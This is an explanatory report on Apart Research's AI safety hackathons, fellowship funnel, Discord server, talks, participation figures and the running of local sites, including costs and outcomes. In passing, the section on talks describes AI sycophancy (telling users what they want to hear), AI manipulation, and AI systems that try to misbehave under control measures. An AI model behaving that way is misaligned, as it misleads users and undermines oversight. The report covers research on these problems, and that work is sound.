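# Apart Research's Discord server, recorded talks and local hackathon sites as a route into AI safety research

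## What Apart Research does and how Esben Kran means it to recruit researchers

Apart Research is a non-profit that runs weekend hackathons on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It invites the strongest teams into longer research programmes. Esben Kran co-founded it in 2022. In these hackathons, which Apart also calls Sprints, small teams do a piece of research and hand in a short written report. Some participants work from home, and others gather at local sites where volunteers host them. Participants connect through a Discord chat server and a series of online talks. Apart works remotely, with people in several countries, and had about four full-time staff in November 2025.

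Kran moved into AI safety from a neighbouring technical field after a few meetings, a route that looks much like the one Apart offers to others. In a biography that Apart Research published while he was its director, he describes co-founding a video game studio and then choosing to work on brain-computer interfaces, because he thought AI could too easily be used for harm. He studied cognitive science with that aim and went to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022 to look for work in that field. Conversations with AI safety researchers there made him reconsider when human-level AI might arrive, and he noticed that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was already writing more than 15% of his code. He founded Apart soon afterwards.

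### From a weekend to a paper

Jaime Raldúa, who now heads Apart, described its programme in the forum post *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025). It starts with a 48-hour hackathon. In the Studio, which lasts four to six weeks, hackathon teams turn their project into a research proposal. They then turn the proposal into a paper for an academic conference during the Fellowship, which lasts four to six months. Apart added the Studio before the existing Fellowship, formerly called Apart Lab, in late 2024 to make the whole sequence more efficient.

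Anyone can enter a hackathon for free, with no background in AI safety. Outside judges score the reports and write critiques, which teams receive without the judges' names. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports from a September 2026 hackathon on responding to AI incidents. He gave each report three scores from one to five, for how much the work would matter if it succeeded, how soundly the team had done it and how clearly they had written it up. A three means what a competent team should manage in a weekend, and Apart expects no more than about 5 to 10% of projects to earn a five on any one score. Apart suggested that judges spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report, including the critique.

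That is not long, given that the judges' reviews decide which teams go further. Schipper checked whether his own scoring had been consistent and found that his average score for clarity rose from 2.50 over the first four reports to 3.25 over the last four. The later reports may just have been better written, and eight reports is a small sample. But when he reread the first four, he concluded that he had treated two of them too harshly. Unless several judges read each report, a team near the cut-off could win or lose its invitation because of the order in which one judge read the reports.

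To get into the Studio, an invited team has about two weeks to rework its weekend report into a polished blog post, according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*. The exercise mainly tests whether people can explain their research to others. Apart looks for a "meaningful improvement" on the original report, such as more samples, an analysis of uncertainty, better plots or a comparison with the most similar earlier work. It advises teams against trying to improve the method, because they would probably take on too much.

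Those who get in spend about four more weeks on a formal proposal, which may also serve as a grant application. According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, they get guides and templates, can request feedback sessions in a Discord voice channel, and record their progress on a short weekly form. Apart then chooses Fellowship teams based on their proposals, but it also wants people who are committed, work well with others remotely and have the time. It sometimes rejects a reliable person's proposal but offers them a place on another team.

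Fellows work remotely for at least ten hours a week over 12 to 24 weeks, according to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart Research's guide to the fellowships. They are lead authors of whatever they publish. Apart gives them computing credits and support for conference travel but, by default, no stipend. Project managers do most of the supervising and senior scientists relatively little, so Apart can take on more teams with the expert mentors it has, though fellows presumably see less of those experts.

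Few hackathon projects lead to the Fellowship. Apart Research usually invites the top 5 to 20% of projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants advance to the Fellowship. If teams and individuals advance at similar rates, 2 to 8 of every 100 projects reach the Fellowship. The hackathon that Schipper judged drew 234 reports, so about 5 to 19 of them would do so.

Raldúa calls this "a funnel with a wide entry and a narrow exit". Writing as JaimeRV, he said that Apart would rather concentrate its resources on the most promising people and projects than push everyone through, and that those who leave early still gain research experience and a piece of work to show. His cost figures partly explain this approach. A hackathon for 300 people costs about $12,500, or roughly $42 a head, compared with about $1,000 for a Studio place and about $5,000 for a Fellowship place. Apart can therefore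 afford to let almost anyone in for a weekend, but choosing the wrong fellow is expensive.

### Kran's case for the model

Most of this design dates from Kran's time in charge. In late 2024, when he and the physicist Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier were co-directors, Apart Research explained its reasoning in a proposal on Manifund, a public fundraising website. It most wanted to recruit senior professionals who were highly competent in technical fields relevant to AI safety but might be unable to move to another city or explore a new career full-time. A hackathon takes one weekend. They find out whether the work suits them, meet possible collaborators and complete a pilot experiment, without having to tell an employer.

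The proposal contrasts Apart's events with academic workshops, where people present experiments they have already done. At Apart's events, participants do the experiments during the weekend, so Apart can judge new work when it decides whom to invite. Apart wrote that it found talent on merit, "disregarding CVs", because this brings more varied viewpoints into AI safety and picks out teams that can work fast. Selecting for speed is debatable. Some good researchers are slow, and a parent or a shift worker may not have a free weekend. The Studio only partly corrects for this, since a team has to do well in the weekend before it gets the extra weeks.

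Apart also meant the search to be worldwide. It had by then held hackathons with partners on every inhabited continent, and it wanted local organisers to host their own, partly so that talented people from places with little AI safety research could enter on the same terms as everyone else.

The last stage of Apart's route into research is publishing papers. Its 2024 proposal listed the risk that its programmes would do little for participants' careers, and one proposed remedy was to strengthen their CVs with peer-reviewed papers. Apart estimated the direct cost at $7,266 per paper, after allowing for teams that never publish. Apart ignores CVs when it admits participants, but improving them makes sense if employers still read them. In November 2025, after Kran had left the post, Raldúa said more bluntly that publications "provide the professional credentials" for a change of career.

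In 2025, Kran defended the model in a long public reply to a donor, disputing that Apart is "an undergraduate talent pipeline". He wrote that its impact was mostly on mid-career people from adjacent technical fields, though it gave anyone a chance based on the quality of their work. He said most hackathon participants were graduate students or further along in their careers, and about 30 to 40% were mid-career, a figure he said he could double-check.

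If that estimate is right, mid-career people are still a minority at the hackathons. In later figures, Apart Research reports that 74% of the participants in its fellowship programmes are working professionals, with a median of 4.3 years' experience, which is rather short for a "senior professional". The 74% figure is more favourable to Kran, but it cannot confirm his estimate of who attends the hackathons, because most hackathon participants never reach the fellowships.

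Kran said most of Apart's staff time went into the later programmes, which help people around the world become researchers on their own schedule. He was responding to the view that Apart "just does hackathons". Between 9 and 15 of its researchers had attended each of the three most recent major machine learning conferences. He conceded that this work was less visible than it should have been on LessWrong, a discussion site where he wanted funders to notice it.

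He also rejected the narrower description of Apart as focused on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. He wrote that Apart's early papers reflected the interests of a former research director, but that its aim was to explore neglected topics. He added that an organisation wanting to please funders would choose more popular ones.

### The 2025 appeal

Apart Research appealed on Manifund for $954,800, enough for twelve months, and said that its existing funding would end in June 2025. Pay for the equivalent of eight full-time staff made up nearly three quarters of the budget. Raising $238,700 would keep research and events going for three months. With $120,000, Apart expected to keep a foothold in the field but to cut staff and all its programmes. It had raised about $680,000 over the previous year.

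The donor had asked Kran why an organisation with eight staff had no reserve, and whether it had grown too fast. Kran began by explaining that there are few funders. Apart could find money for particular research projects fairly easily, but general support for field-building (increasing the number and skill of people in a field, rather than doing the research itself) came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

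Apart had been confident of getting a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund because it had done better than promised with its previous grant, but the fund refused. According to Kran, who is the only source for the ranking, Apart's application was the second-highest-rated on its grant officer's list, but the fund was short of money and could not afford a grant of that size.

Kran was more critical of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It had provided less than Apart hoped, and he thought Apart had been unlucky in how closely its staff looked at the applications and had been given no chance to answer their doubts. But when commenters suggested that Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, Kran said it had not, and that its few smaller grants had been pivotal. The grant record fits his description of it as a minority funder. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment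 Hackathons (2025)* lists a grant of $161,280 in January 2025 for monthly hackathons, after earlier support in December 2022. If Apart received all of the January 2025 grant within the year before the appeal, that grant made up just under a quarter of the $680,000.

Kran also listed what Apart itself had got wrong:

- It had not kept track of its funders' own shortfalls, which he considered especially important in this case.
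- It had assumed that money for AI safety would grow along with AI capabilities, and had read too much into its past success with grants.
- It had expanded along the trend of its income from 2022 to 2024, and might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer.
- It had spent too little time with funders in San Francisco and London, and had told the AI safety community too little about its results.

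He did not think the list amounted to mismanagement. He pointed out that the budget had grown by no more than 50% from the year before, and he believed the team had acted as well as it could.

Apart survived at about half its former size. In November 2025, JaimeRV put the staff at roughly four and reported five hackathons since June, including Apart's largest so far. He also wrote that Apart didn't have the capacity to support all its qualified applicants, and that for the same reason it had one paper at the main NeurIPS conference that year when it could have had two. In 2025 Apart depended on a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, for accounting, legal support and non-profit status, and budgeted $47,600 for this, but the donation site Every.org now lists Apart Research as a US tax-exempt charity in its own right.

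### Apart since Kran left the post

The 2025 appeal listed Kran as co-founder and advisor, with no executive title. Later in the campaign, Apart Research told a supporter that he had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and that his main task was to find a replacement. Meanwhile, he was building Seldon, which the team described as a for-profit "sister organization" that would scale up security technology for advanced AI. By November, Raldúa was calling Kran "our previous CEO". Raldúa, a machine learning engineer who had been on the leadership team during the search, took the job himself.

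Apart Research's *About* page from October 2026 lists Kran as a board member and Hoelscher-Obermaier as a research advisor. The team is back up to eight people, but its work has changed. Four are scientists and engineers in a new Research Division that studies harmful manipulation by AI systems, and only two have titles that refer to the hackathons or the Fellowship. Kran's claim that most staff time goes into helping other people become researchers may no longer be true.

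The stages have also changed. Apart's fellowship guide still included the Studio in May 2026, but the October page mentions only hackathons and fellowships. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) announces a hackathon on 11 to 13 December about telling autonomous AI agents from human-steered ones. It offers selected teams the chance to continue through the Fellowship and does not mention the Studio. Apart seems to have dropped the Studio or merged it into the Fellowship. The hackathon page's menu also lists a new programme, Grand Challenges, on hard open problems in AI safety. The hackathon is still free and open to beginners, although the sign-up form now has optional fields for a LinkedIn profile and current job.

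Some newer fellowships depart from Kran's model. In Partnered Fellowships, outside organisations set the research agenda, and some recruit people who have never entered a hackathon. Apart and Atlas Computing did so in May 2026 for part-time projects on software verification, through a notice titled *Applications open for the secure program synthesis*. Foresight Institute's profile *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* describes a larger departure, a 2026 Apart Fellowship in San Francisco and Berlin that is in person and full-time for six to eight weeks. That format would rule out many of the employed professionals for whom Apart under Kran designed its part-time, remote version.

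## The Discord server, the talks and how many people they reach

People who join an Apart hackathon from home take part mostly through a Discord server, a set of text and voice channels that they access through a free app. Participants register on the event's web page and join the server, ideally a few days early to find teammates before the weekend starts. They watch an opening talk online, form a team of one to five people and choose a problem within the hackathon's theme. Apart supplies starter code and project ideas, and its staff and mentors answer questions on the server. According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, people who are busy at the start can join partway through.

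Teammates may live many time zones apart. Akash Kundu, who later became an Apart fellow, worked from India with people in New York and Taiwan whom he had not known before the hackathon. He said the mentors helped when the team got stuck. His account appears in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, an announcement for a later hackathon, so Apart presumably chose one of its more satisfied participants.

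By the end of the weekend each team submits a PDF report, with code and data if it has any. Apart does not always publish everything. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for an April 2026 event, all reports would be reviewed for dangerous information before release, with limits on any code or data that would make misuse easier. A few teams can also present their work in person. After a January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation, the organisers invited the top teams to show posters at a workshop in Paris the following month.

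Discord became Apart's main meeting place in late 2022. At a hackathon that autumn, Apart had used GatherTown, a virtual space where people move avatars around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. Kran wrote afterwards that GatherTown was "not good for Q&A". For the next event, Apart would move the opening talk, requests for help, discussions and the search for teammates to Discord, and keep GatherTown open for anyone who liked it.

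Kran didn't say why GatherTown suited questions so badly. A likely reason is that a spoken answer there reaches only the people standing nearby, whereas a question typed on Discord is still there when a mentor in another time zone wakes up. Kran put some of the blame on Apart's organisers, who should have walked around between the groups more. He did have one success with the space, which was removing half the chairs just before the opening talks. He thought an overcrowded event was much more fun than an undercrowded one.

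### Kran's rule for the server

Kran wanted the server to be almost silent between hackathons. He explained this in a comment on *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum*, a May 2025 post by Sarah Cheng, who then led the team that ran the forum. The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A reader had objected to Cheng's aim of "engaging" users because it sounded to them like encouraging compulsive behaviour.

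Kran added that Apart explicitly aimed for little or no interaction on its server between events, "since people should be out in the world doing direct work". Apart would invite them into its own research programme, or they would continue their work elsewhere, "instead of being addicted". He proposed that a community should care about how much its members do with the information they get there rather than how long they stay.

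The quiet periods are fairly short. Apart's calendar lists six hackathons from the end of October 2025 to April 2026, spaced 19 to 47 days apart. Teams in the Studio have also used Discord voice channels for feedback, so Kran is unlikely to have meant that nobody should use the server at all.

His rule would make any count of the server's members hard to interpret. People stay on a Discord server's member list until they leave or a moderator removes them, even if they never open the server again. A silent member might be doing AI safety research somewhere, as Kran hoped, or might have lost interest after one weekend. Counting messages wouldn't distinguish the two, because the server would be just as quiet if members had lost interest. It would be more useful to know how many members are active during a hackathon, how many return for another and what the rest are doing.

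Cheng had argued for the opposite approach a few months earlier. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), she wrote that a central online space builds common knowledge that local groups alone could hardly replace. She cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of highly engaged respondents chose the online community as an important factor in getting involved. One user of her site got a job after a reader of their post encouraged them to apply. A commenter in the same discussion as Kran added that, for 20 years, one or two websites had let isolated people find others who shared their interests, get feedback and become researchers. Apart seems to be looking for similar people.

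Members of a quiet community may also forget about it, as several people who had stopped using the EA Forum told Cheng's team they had. Apart is less exposed to this risk because each new hackathon gives people a reason to come back.

Kran's worry about busy online communities has some support too. One commenter on Cheng's January post had watched two Discord servers drift from serious discussion into casual chat until the early members stopped posting, and the administrator of one eventually closed it. But a server can stay active without becoming a place to chat. *EA London Hackathon Retrospective* describes one the organisers considered, which would persist between events and let people see which projects were under way and who was working on them.

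A channel for unfinished projects would probably help most of Apart's participants. The rule works well for those who reach the Fellowship, but few projects get that far. Everyone else has to continue elsewhere, which is hard for a beginner in a city with no AI safety group. The channel would need some moderation, but it would let them keep working together and would not conflict with Kran's aim of getting people to do research.

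### Keynotes and HackTalks

Apart's talks put beginners in touch with researchers they might otherwise never meet. A hackathon usually has a keynote and several shorter "HackTalks". According to Apart Research's *HackTalk* listing for an event in June 2026, HackTalks last about 15 to 30 minutes, plus 10 to 15 minutes for questions. They take place on Zoom, and Apart livestreams and records them. At that event, Hieu Vu, an engineer turned independent researcher, spoke about how language models refuse requests in languages with little training text, and how researchers can steer a model by changing its internal activity.

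Other speakers have been more senior. David G. Rand, a Cornell professor who studies misinformation and how people change their beliefs, gave the keynote for the January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation. According to Apart Research's *Opening Keynote* announcement, the talk would draw on his *Science* paper about political persuasion by conversational AI and discuss what a system for detecting manipulation would need. At the same hackathon, Lars Malmqvist spoke about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. For a November 2025 hackathon, Apart booked Zainab Ali Majid of Asymmetric Security to discuss how to protect the most valuable AI models from theft.

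The format is older than these examples. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* describes a hackathon with HackTalks and a keynote by Kran, who was then co-director.

Some speakers also represent possible employers. Apart Research ran a hackathon on technical AI governance at the end of January 2026 with the start-up Lucid Computing and the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley. Lucid's co-founder Kristian Rönn gave the keynote, and Peter Barnett of the MIRI team gave another talk. Lucid offered a fast track to interviews for four engineering jobs, and MIRI offered a fast track to its fellowship. A participant could therefore hear a possible employer speak on Friday and have relevant work to show by Sunday, which may help someone trying to change careers more than the talk itself.

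Barnett opened the weekend at the local site in Berkeley with an in-person talk at 6 pm. Apart streamed all the talks live to registered participants, so other sites could show them. The three online talks began at 10 am California time, which is 11:30 pm in India and 2 am in Taiwan. A team spread out like Kundu's would need the recordings. In 2022 Apart couldn't record a presentation at its only local site because it was already sharing the screen to GatherTown. Later it put some talks online to watch at any time. The announcement for the *Multi-Agent Security Hackathon*, for example, links to an introduction by Christian Schroeder de Witt.

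It is hard to tell how many people watch the talks. Apart Research's *HackTalk* (2026) listed 653 people as "going" to a talk by Fabien Roger for a March 2026 hackathon on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they try to misbehave). Apart Research's *AI Control Q&A* (2026) listed 661 for a question-and-answer panel. Audiences for two separate sessions would rarely be so close in size, so these figures are probably registrations, largely by the same people. No dated figures were found for YouTube views, YouTube subscribers or Discord members.

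### How many people take part

Apart publishes running totals of hackathon participants. It rounds them, usually with a plus sign, and nobody outside Apart appears to have checked them.

| Date | Participants | Hackathons |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 900 | 13 |
| Late 2024 | 2,100 | Not given |
| Mid-2025 | 3,500 | 42 |
| November 2025 | 5,000 | 45 |
| January 2026 | 6,000 | 55 |
| April 2026 | 7,000 | 55 |

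Kamil Alaa, who runs Apart's operations, gives the latest total in *AIxBio Hackathon (April 24-26)*. If the totals are right, participation doubled between mid-2025 and April 2026, even though Apart lost about half its staff in 2025. The earlier rise of 1,400 between late 2024 and mid-2025 also looks plausible, since it roughly matches the more than 200 participants a month that Apart reported in its 2025 appeal on Manifund.

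The number of hackathons is harder to believe. It rose by ten between November 2025 and January 2026, but Apart's calendar shows only three hackathons from the start of November to late January. It then stayed at "55+" until April, although Apart had held two more by then. Apart may have started counting partners' events, or it may update the participant and hackathon counts at different times. Either way, dividing participants by hackathons gives a poor estimate of a typical event's size.

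Apart's own web pages have also given inconsistent figures. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded 3,000 participants from Apart's impact page and 3,500 from its donation page, when Apart was already advertising 6,000 elsewhere. The lower numbers are probably out of date. The same Longterm Wiki entry lists more than 50 locations, while Apart's Meetup profile lists more than 200.

A more serious problem is that Apart does not define a participant. The hackathon on AI manipulation drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects, according to Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues. Teams had at most five people, so the 70 projects account for no more than 350 people, and at least 150 participants submitted nothing. Apart had also promised "500+ builders globally" in its invitation to Rand's opening keynote, before the work began. The figure looks like a count of sign-ups, or even a target that Apart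 later reported as a result.

Some of those 150 people may have worked all weekend without finishing. At the local site in Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day of a 2026 hackathon submitted a report, according to *Running the Bogotá hub*. Others sign up but never start. In 2022 Kran reported 29 sign-ups and 15 participants for one event, so he then counted only people who took part as participants. If Apart has since switched to counting sign-ups, its growth is smaller than the table suggests.

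The definition also affects Raldúa's figure of about $42 per person for a hackathon. If he counted sign-ups, and no more than 70% of them submit a report, as in January, Apart pays at least about $60 for each person who submits one.

Apart probably counts people again each time they enter, since it doesn't describe any of these totals as unique individuals. Some people seem to come back. In May 2024, AI Alignment and Rationality's *Session 13* (2024) recorded a club's preparations for an Apart hackathon that began two weeks after the previous one. Most members didn't expect to take part intensively so soon, but one already had an idea for a project. The number of reports is a more reliable measure of activity, though it doesn't show how many of the people writing them are new. The manipulation hackathon in January 2026 had 70 reports, and the one on AI incidents that September had 234.

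## How to run a local site, what it costs and what goes wrong

Apart chooses the theme, runs the registration platform, streams the talks, organises the judging and pays the prizes. The host of a local site finds a venue, recruits participants, feeds them and helps them during the weekend.

Early hosts liked this arrangement because it spared them the hardest preparation. Renan Araujo ran a site with about 30 participants in spring 2023 for Condor Camp, which looked for AI safety talent among Brazilian university students. In a comment on Apart Research's 2023 funding request, he wrote that Condor Camp had considered holding its own hackathon, but that thinking up good questions and finding speakers and mentors would have been too much work, and that Apart "solved that bottleneck". Erin Robertson, who hosted three hackathons at the London EA Hub, added that they let her run technical events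 without spending much effort on mentoring. Both were recommending Apart to funders, and a host with a bad experience would have been less likely to comment, though Araujo did have doubts about the quality of the projects.

*Join the interpretability research hackathon* lists three local sites for Apart's November 2022 hackathon, in London, Aarhus and Tallinn. *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* advertised 12 for March 2023, and JaimeRV counted 15 at the large hackathon of November 2025. The number of sites per hackathon has therefore grown slowly since 2023, so much of the growth in participation must have come from people at home or from bigger sites. Sites vary widely in size and don't always last. The event page for AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart Research Sprint* lists only five attendees, and Condor Camp has since closed, according to *Latin America in search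 of its stake in AI safety*.

The fullest accounts of hosting come from the Global South AI Safety Hackathon of 19 to 21 June 2026, which had 17 sites in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and drew 216 reports. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes how Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, organised a site largely alone, starting six weeks before the event. *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues, 2026) describes how six organisers spent three months preparing sites in Mérida and Guadalajara.

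These hosts also did some of Apart's usual work. The Latin American organisers agreed on four shared research tracks, Gelves proposed an additional topic on lethal autonomous weapons, and both teams recruited judges.

### Recruiting and selecting participants

Gelves advises hosts to find impressive judges and speakers before they start advertising. His judges came from organisations including OpenAI, Google and UC Berkeley, and almost all were Colombian or lived in Colombia. He thinks this did more than anything else to attract strong applicants. A congressman who had co-written a bill on autonomous weapons may have attracted some too, although he later cancelled.

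Gelves used AI tools for much of the routine work. Coding agents helped him build a bilingual website, find the WhatsApp groups of Colombian technology communities and draft a message for each group. He also sent automated, personalised emails to about 50 professors. The messages, emails and LinkedIn posts brought more than 3,000 people to the website, and 179 applied. About $180 of paid advertising on LinkedIn produced 10,000 views but only one application.

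The Mexican team relied more on institutions. It found out what AI safety research already existed in Mexico, formed partnerships with universities and held introductory talks in the months before the hackathon. Most participants came from two partner universities. Montalvo and colleagues believe the talks clearly improved the proposals, but they had no similar group without talks for comparison. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa offered a 500-rand gift to anyone who referred one of the top three participants in Africa, so it had to pay only if a referred participant placed that high.

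A host also has to decide whether to admit everyone. Bengaluru had open registration, and Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* page listed 81 people as going. Registration in Johannesburg, Cape Town and New Delhi required the host's approval. Gelves asked applicants which problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, then accepted about 60 people for roughly 40 places, giving priority to those who already knew something about AI safety.

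Gelves says that the answers predict the quality of a report better than credentials do, though he gives no figures and it was his first event. The question is still worth asking because it makes people think of a project before they arrive. It also fits Apart's policy of ignoring CVs. Open entry makes more sense for a site that has spare room or is mainly meant to introduce people to the field. Nobody at the Mexican sites had done AI safety research before.

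### Choosing a venue and speakers

Gelves rented a large Airbnb house for three nights, where participants could work through the night and those from other cities could sleep. Most of the nine people who answered a survey about the site said the house was part of why the weekend worked. But its internet was unreliable, so participants used their own mobile data, and Gelves had to rent furniture and audiovisual equipment.

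A university or public building usually has tables, a projector and a decent connection, and the Mexican team got both of its venues free. It found the Guadalajara venue, a state innovation centre, through its search for judges and speakers. Limited opening hours can be a problem. Participants in Johannesburg could work from 10 am to 6 pm on Saturday and Sunday, according to AI Safety South Africa, and Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* notice for New Delhi listed the IIT Delhi venue for Saturday only. A host with a university contact should probably take the free room if it stays open late on Sunday, when teams are finishing their reports. Otherwise a house is worth the money if the host tests the internet first.

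Streamed talks are free for a site and give it speakers it could not attract on its own. The *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* page for Da Nang, in Vietnam, advertised talks by people from OpenAI and Stanford. The site in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, planned to stream Apart's keynotes and mentoring sessions. Local speakers take more work to find, but they can stay and help. In Bogotá, six outside speakers also acted as mentors, and they gave their talks around lunchtime to avoid interrupting the research.

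### What went wrong during the weekend

The opening evening in Bogotá went badly. Gelves, short of sleep after a week of intense preparation, handed the opening to an early-career volunteer without checking the material. The volunteer's introduction and AI-generated talk on governance failed to engage the audience, as did the recorded introduction to technical AI safety that followed. Gelves thinks these sessions may have reduced attendance for the rest of the weekend. The two weak talks put the recording at a disadvantage, but a live speaker could have noticed that people were losing interest and adapted.

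Team formation was confusing because participants had not seen a list of who was coming or what they wanted to work on. One of the best participants dropped out, partly because he could not tell who would make a good teammate. Gelves plans to publish a board of participants and projects next time. Every applicant had described a project, so he already had most of the content for a board and could have asked permission to share the descriptions.

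In Mexico, the organisers held a three-hour practice hackathon on the first day, which showed that many participants had what Montalvo and colleagues call an "industry MVP mindset". They expected to build a minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release to users, whereas Apart wanted a research question and evidence that bears on it. Three hours is a large part of a weekend, but the practice gave mentors time to redirect teams before they had built the wrong thing.

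The mentors at the house in Bogotá were strong on governance, but the best technical mentors were available only online, and technical teams said they needed more support in person. Gelves attributes this to a shortage of technical AI safety researchers in Colombia, since most Colombian ones live abroad. His experience suggests that Robertson's remark about mentoring doesn't apply everywhere. Beginners may be reluctant to post a basic question on a Discord server full of strangers, but someone in the room can notice that they are stuck. The Mexican sites had six mentors, 12 speakers, 12 judges and six volunteers for 65 participants, though some people may have had more than one role.

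Teams in Bogotá also had to pay for their own computing. In November 2025, JaimeRV had written that every hackathon team received $400 in free computing from Apart's partners, and the Da Nang site also promised credits on its page. Gelves secured none. Hosts should settle with Apart whether teams will get credits before they advertise, because it affects which projects a team can attempt.

The last day in Bogotá fell on a national election, which Gelves had not planned for. One of the strongest people he had accepted had to work at a polling station, and others arrived late or left early. Of the 33 people who came on Friday, 24 were still working on Sunday. About 15 presented their projects that evening, and 12 stayed until 5 am to finish. The site produced 11 reports.

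### How many people turn up

Hosts can expect to lose roughly 40 to 50% of the people on their list before the event begins.

| Event | Expected | Came | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart's first hackathon, 2022 | 29 | 15 | 52% |
| Bogotá, 2026 | About 60 | 33 | 55% |
| Mérida and Guadalajara, 2026 | 106 | 65 | 61% |

The Bogotá figure counts only people Gelves had accepted, while the others count everyone who signed up. Attendance was lower in Bogotá than in Mexico, even though careful selection might have produced a group more likely to attend. The election may explain the difference. The Mexican total also includes three people who took part online.

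Gelves recommends accepting about 50% more people than a site has room for, but his results suggest this is too few. With 55% attendance, he would have needed to accept about 73 people to fill 40 places. A host who accepts extra people needs some spare space in case more come than expected.

Food is easier to adjust than space if the caterer allows it. Gelves paid in advance for too many meals, enough to feed 40 people through Sunday, and Sunday's lunch was still disappointing. Ordering each day's food separately would have avoided much of the waste.

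### What a site costs

The Bogotá site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee. Apart paid about $3,030 of this, and Gelves's group, AI Safety Colombia, paid the rest.

| Item | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Meals and snacks | $1,594 | $48 |
| House | $528 | $16 |
| Furniture, equipment and materials | $411 | $12 |
| AI tools | $329 | $10 |
| Travel for people from other cities | $306 | $9 |
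| LinkedIn advertising | $177 | $5 |
| Local transport and other costs | $84 | $3 |

The two Mexican sites together cost 38,728 pesos, or about $35 per participant. Montalvo and colleagues attribute the low cost to free venues and a small budget spent mainly on food and logistics. But the house, furniture and equipment in Bogotá account for only about $28 of the $69 difference per participant between Bogotá and Mexico. AI tools, travel and advertising account for up to $25 more, and food for at least $13, since catering in Bogotá cost more per person than everything the Mexican team bought.

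Low attendance also raised the cost per person in Bogotá, which would have been about $86 if all 40 places had been filled at the same total cost. A host on a tight budget could save the most by finding a free room, serving simpler meals and skipping the advertisements.

A site's costs are in addition to Apart's central spending, which was roughly $42 per participant according to JaimeRV's figures. The Bogotá site spent about $310 per report, and the Mexican sites spent about $120.

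These figures exclude pay for the organisers, who were all volunteers. Neither account gives their hours, but even 100 paid hours at $20 an hour would have added about $60 per person in Bogotá. The Mexican team had more organisers and prepared for twice as long, so paying everyone could remove much of its cost advantage.

### How the sites' projects compared

Bogotá did best in the judging. Gelves compared the 17 sites using Apart's internal catalogue of projects. The table below shows the sites with at least five reports. Awards include both winners and honourable mentions.

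| Site | Reports | In the top 20% | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| New Delhi | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Mérida | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hanoi | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Santa Cruz | 5 | 0 | 0 |

If every report had the same 20% chance of reaching the top fifth, a site with 11 reports would have six or more there only about 1% of the time. So Bogotá's result is probably not just luck, although one such result is less surprising among 17 sites. Gelves had chosen about a third of his applicants and favoured people who knew the field, so he may have started with a stronger group. New Delhi also required approval and had only two of its 21 reports in the top fifth, but its notice doesn't describe how the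 host chose people.

The other 16 sites placed 24 of their 118 reports in the top fifth, almost exactly the average for the whole hackathon. Teams also didn't need a site to win. By Gelves's figures, two of the six winning teams were in Bogotá and none were at the other sites, so the other four apparently worked outside the sites, including one in the Colombian city of Cali. Apart had reserved three of the six prizes for Latin America, so Bogotá's teams competed for those only against teams from their region.

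These comparisons rely on self-reported locations. Someone who worked at home in New Delhi could be counted under that city's site, whereas Gelves counted only teams physically present in Bogotá. Montalvo and colleagues report 19 Mexican projects, but Gelves's table has 14 for Mérida and Guadalajara combined. The three online participants are too few to make up the other five teams, at about three people each, so some teams may have given other locations.

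One of the 19 Mexican projects reached the top 20% and four reached the top half, where an average group would have had nine or ten. This may be a good result for people with almost no experience, as Montalvo and colleagues believe, but most participants in Bogotá were also new to AI safety research. The Mexican sites did reach nearly twice as many people for less money, which may matter more than the rankings to a group that wants to introduce students to the field.

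### After the weekend

Both teams regard the follow-up as more important than the event. The Bogotá team has held a picnic, talked individually with participants, run a contest for the best LinkedIn post about the hackathon and shared entry-level opportunities daily in a WhatsApp group. One speaker is also discussing a local research group on AI control. The Mexican team has attracted interest from three research centres and the Jalisco state government, which could help it find venues and mentors again.

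This work has no obvious end date, and Gelves does it around a full-time job. He concludes that organiser time limited the Bogotá site more than talent or money did. His shortage of technical mentors suggests that expertise was also a limit, and he stands to benefit from this conclusion because he is seeking funding to organise full-time. But the opening session went wrong when he was exhausted and had no experienced colleague to take over. He also says participants now want to keep working together and need more help than a part-time volunteer can give.

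## How many participants moved into AI safety work

By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations, according to JaimeRV. Apart had reported 26 in its funding appeal a few months earlier. A placement seems to mean that a participant later took a job or something similar, but neither document defines the term.

Apart had reached 105 fellows and more than 5,000 hackathon participants by November. Thirty is 29% of 105 and 0.6% of 5,000, but neither percentage is a true placement rate.

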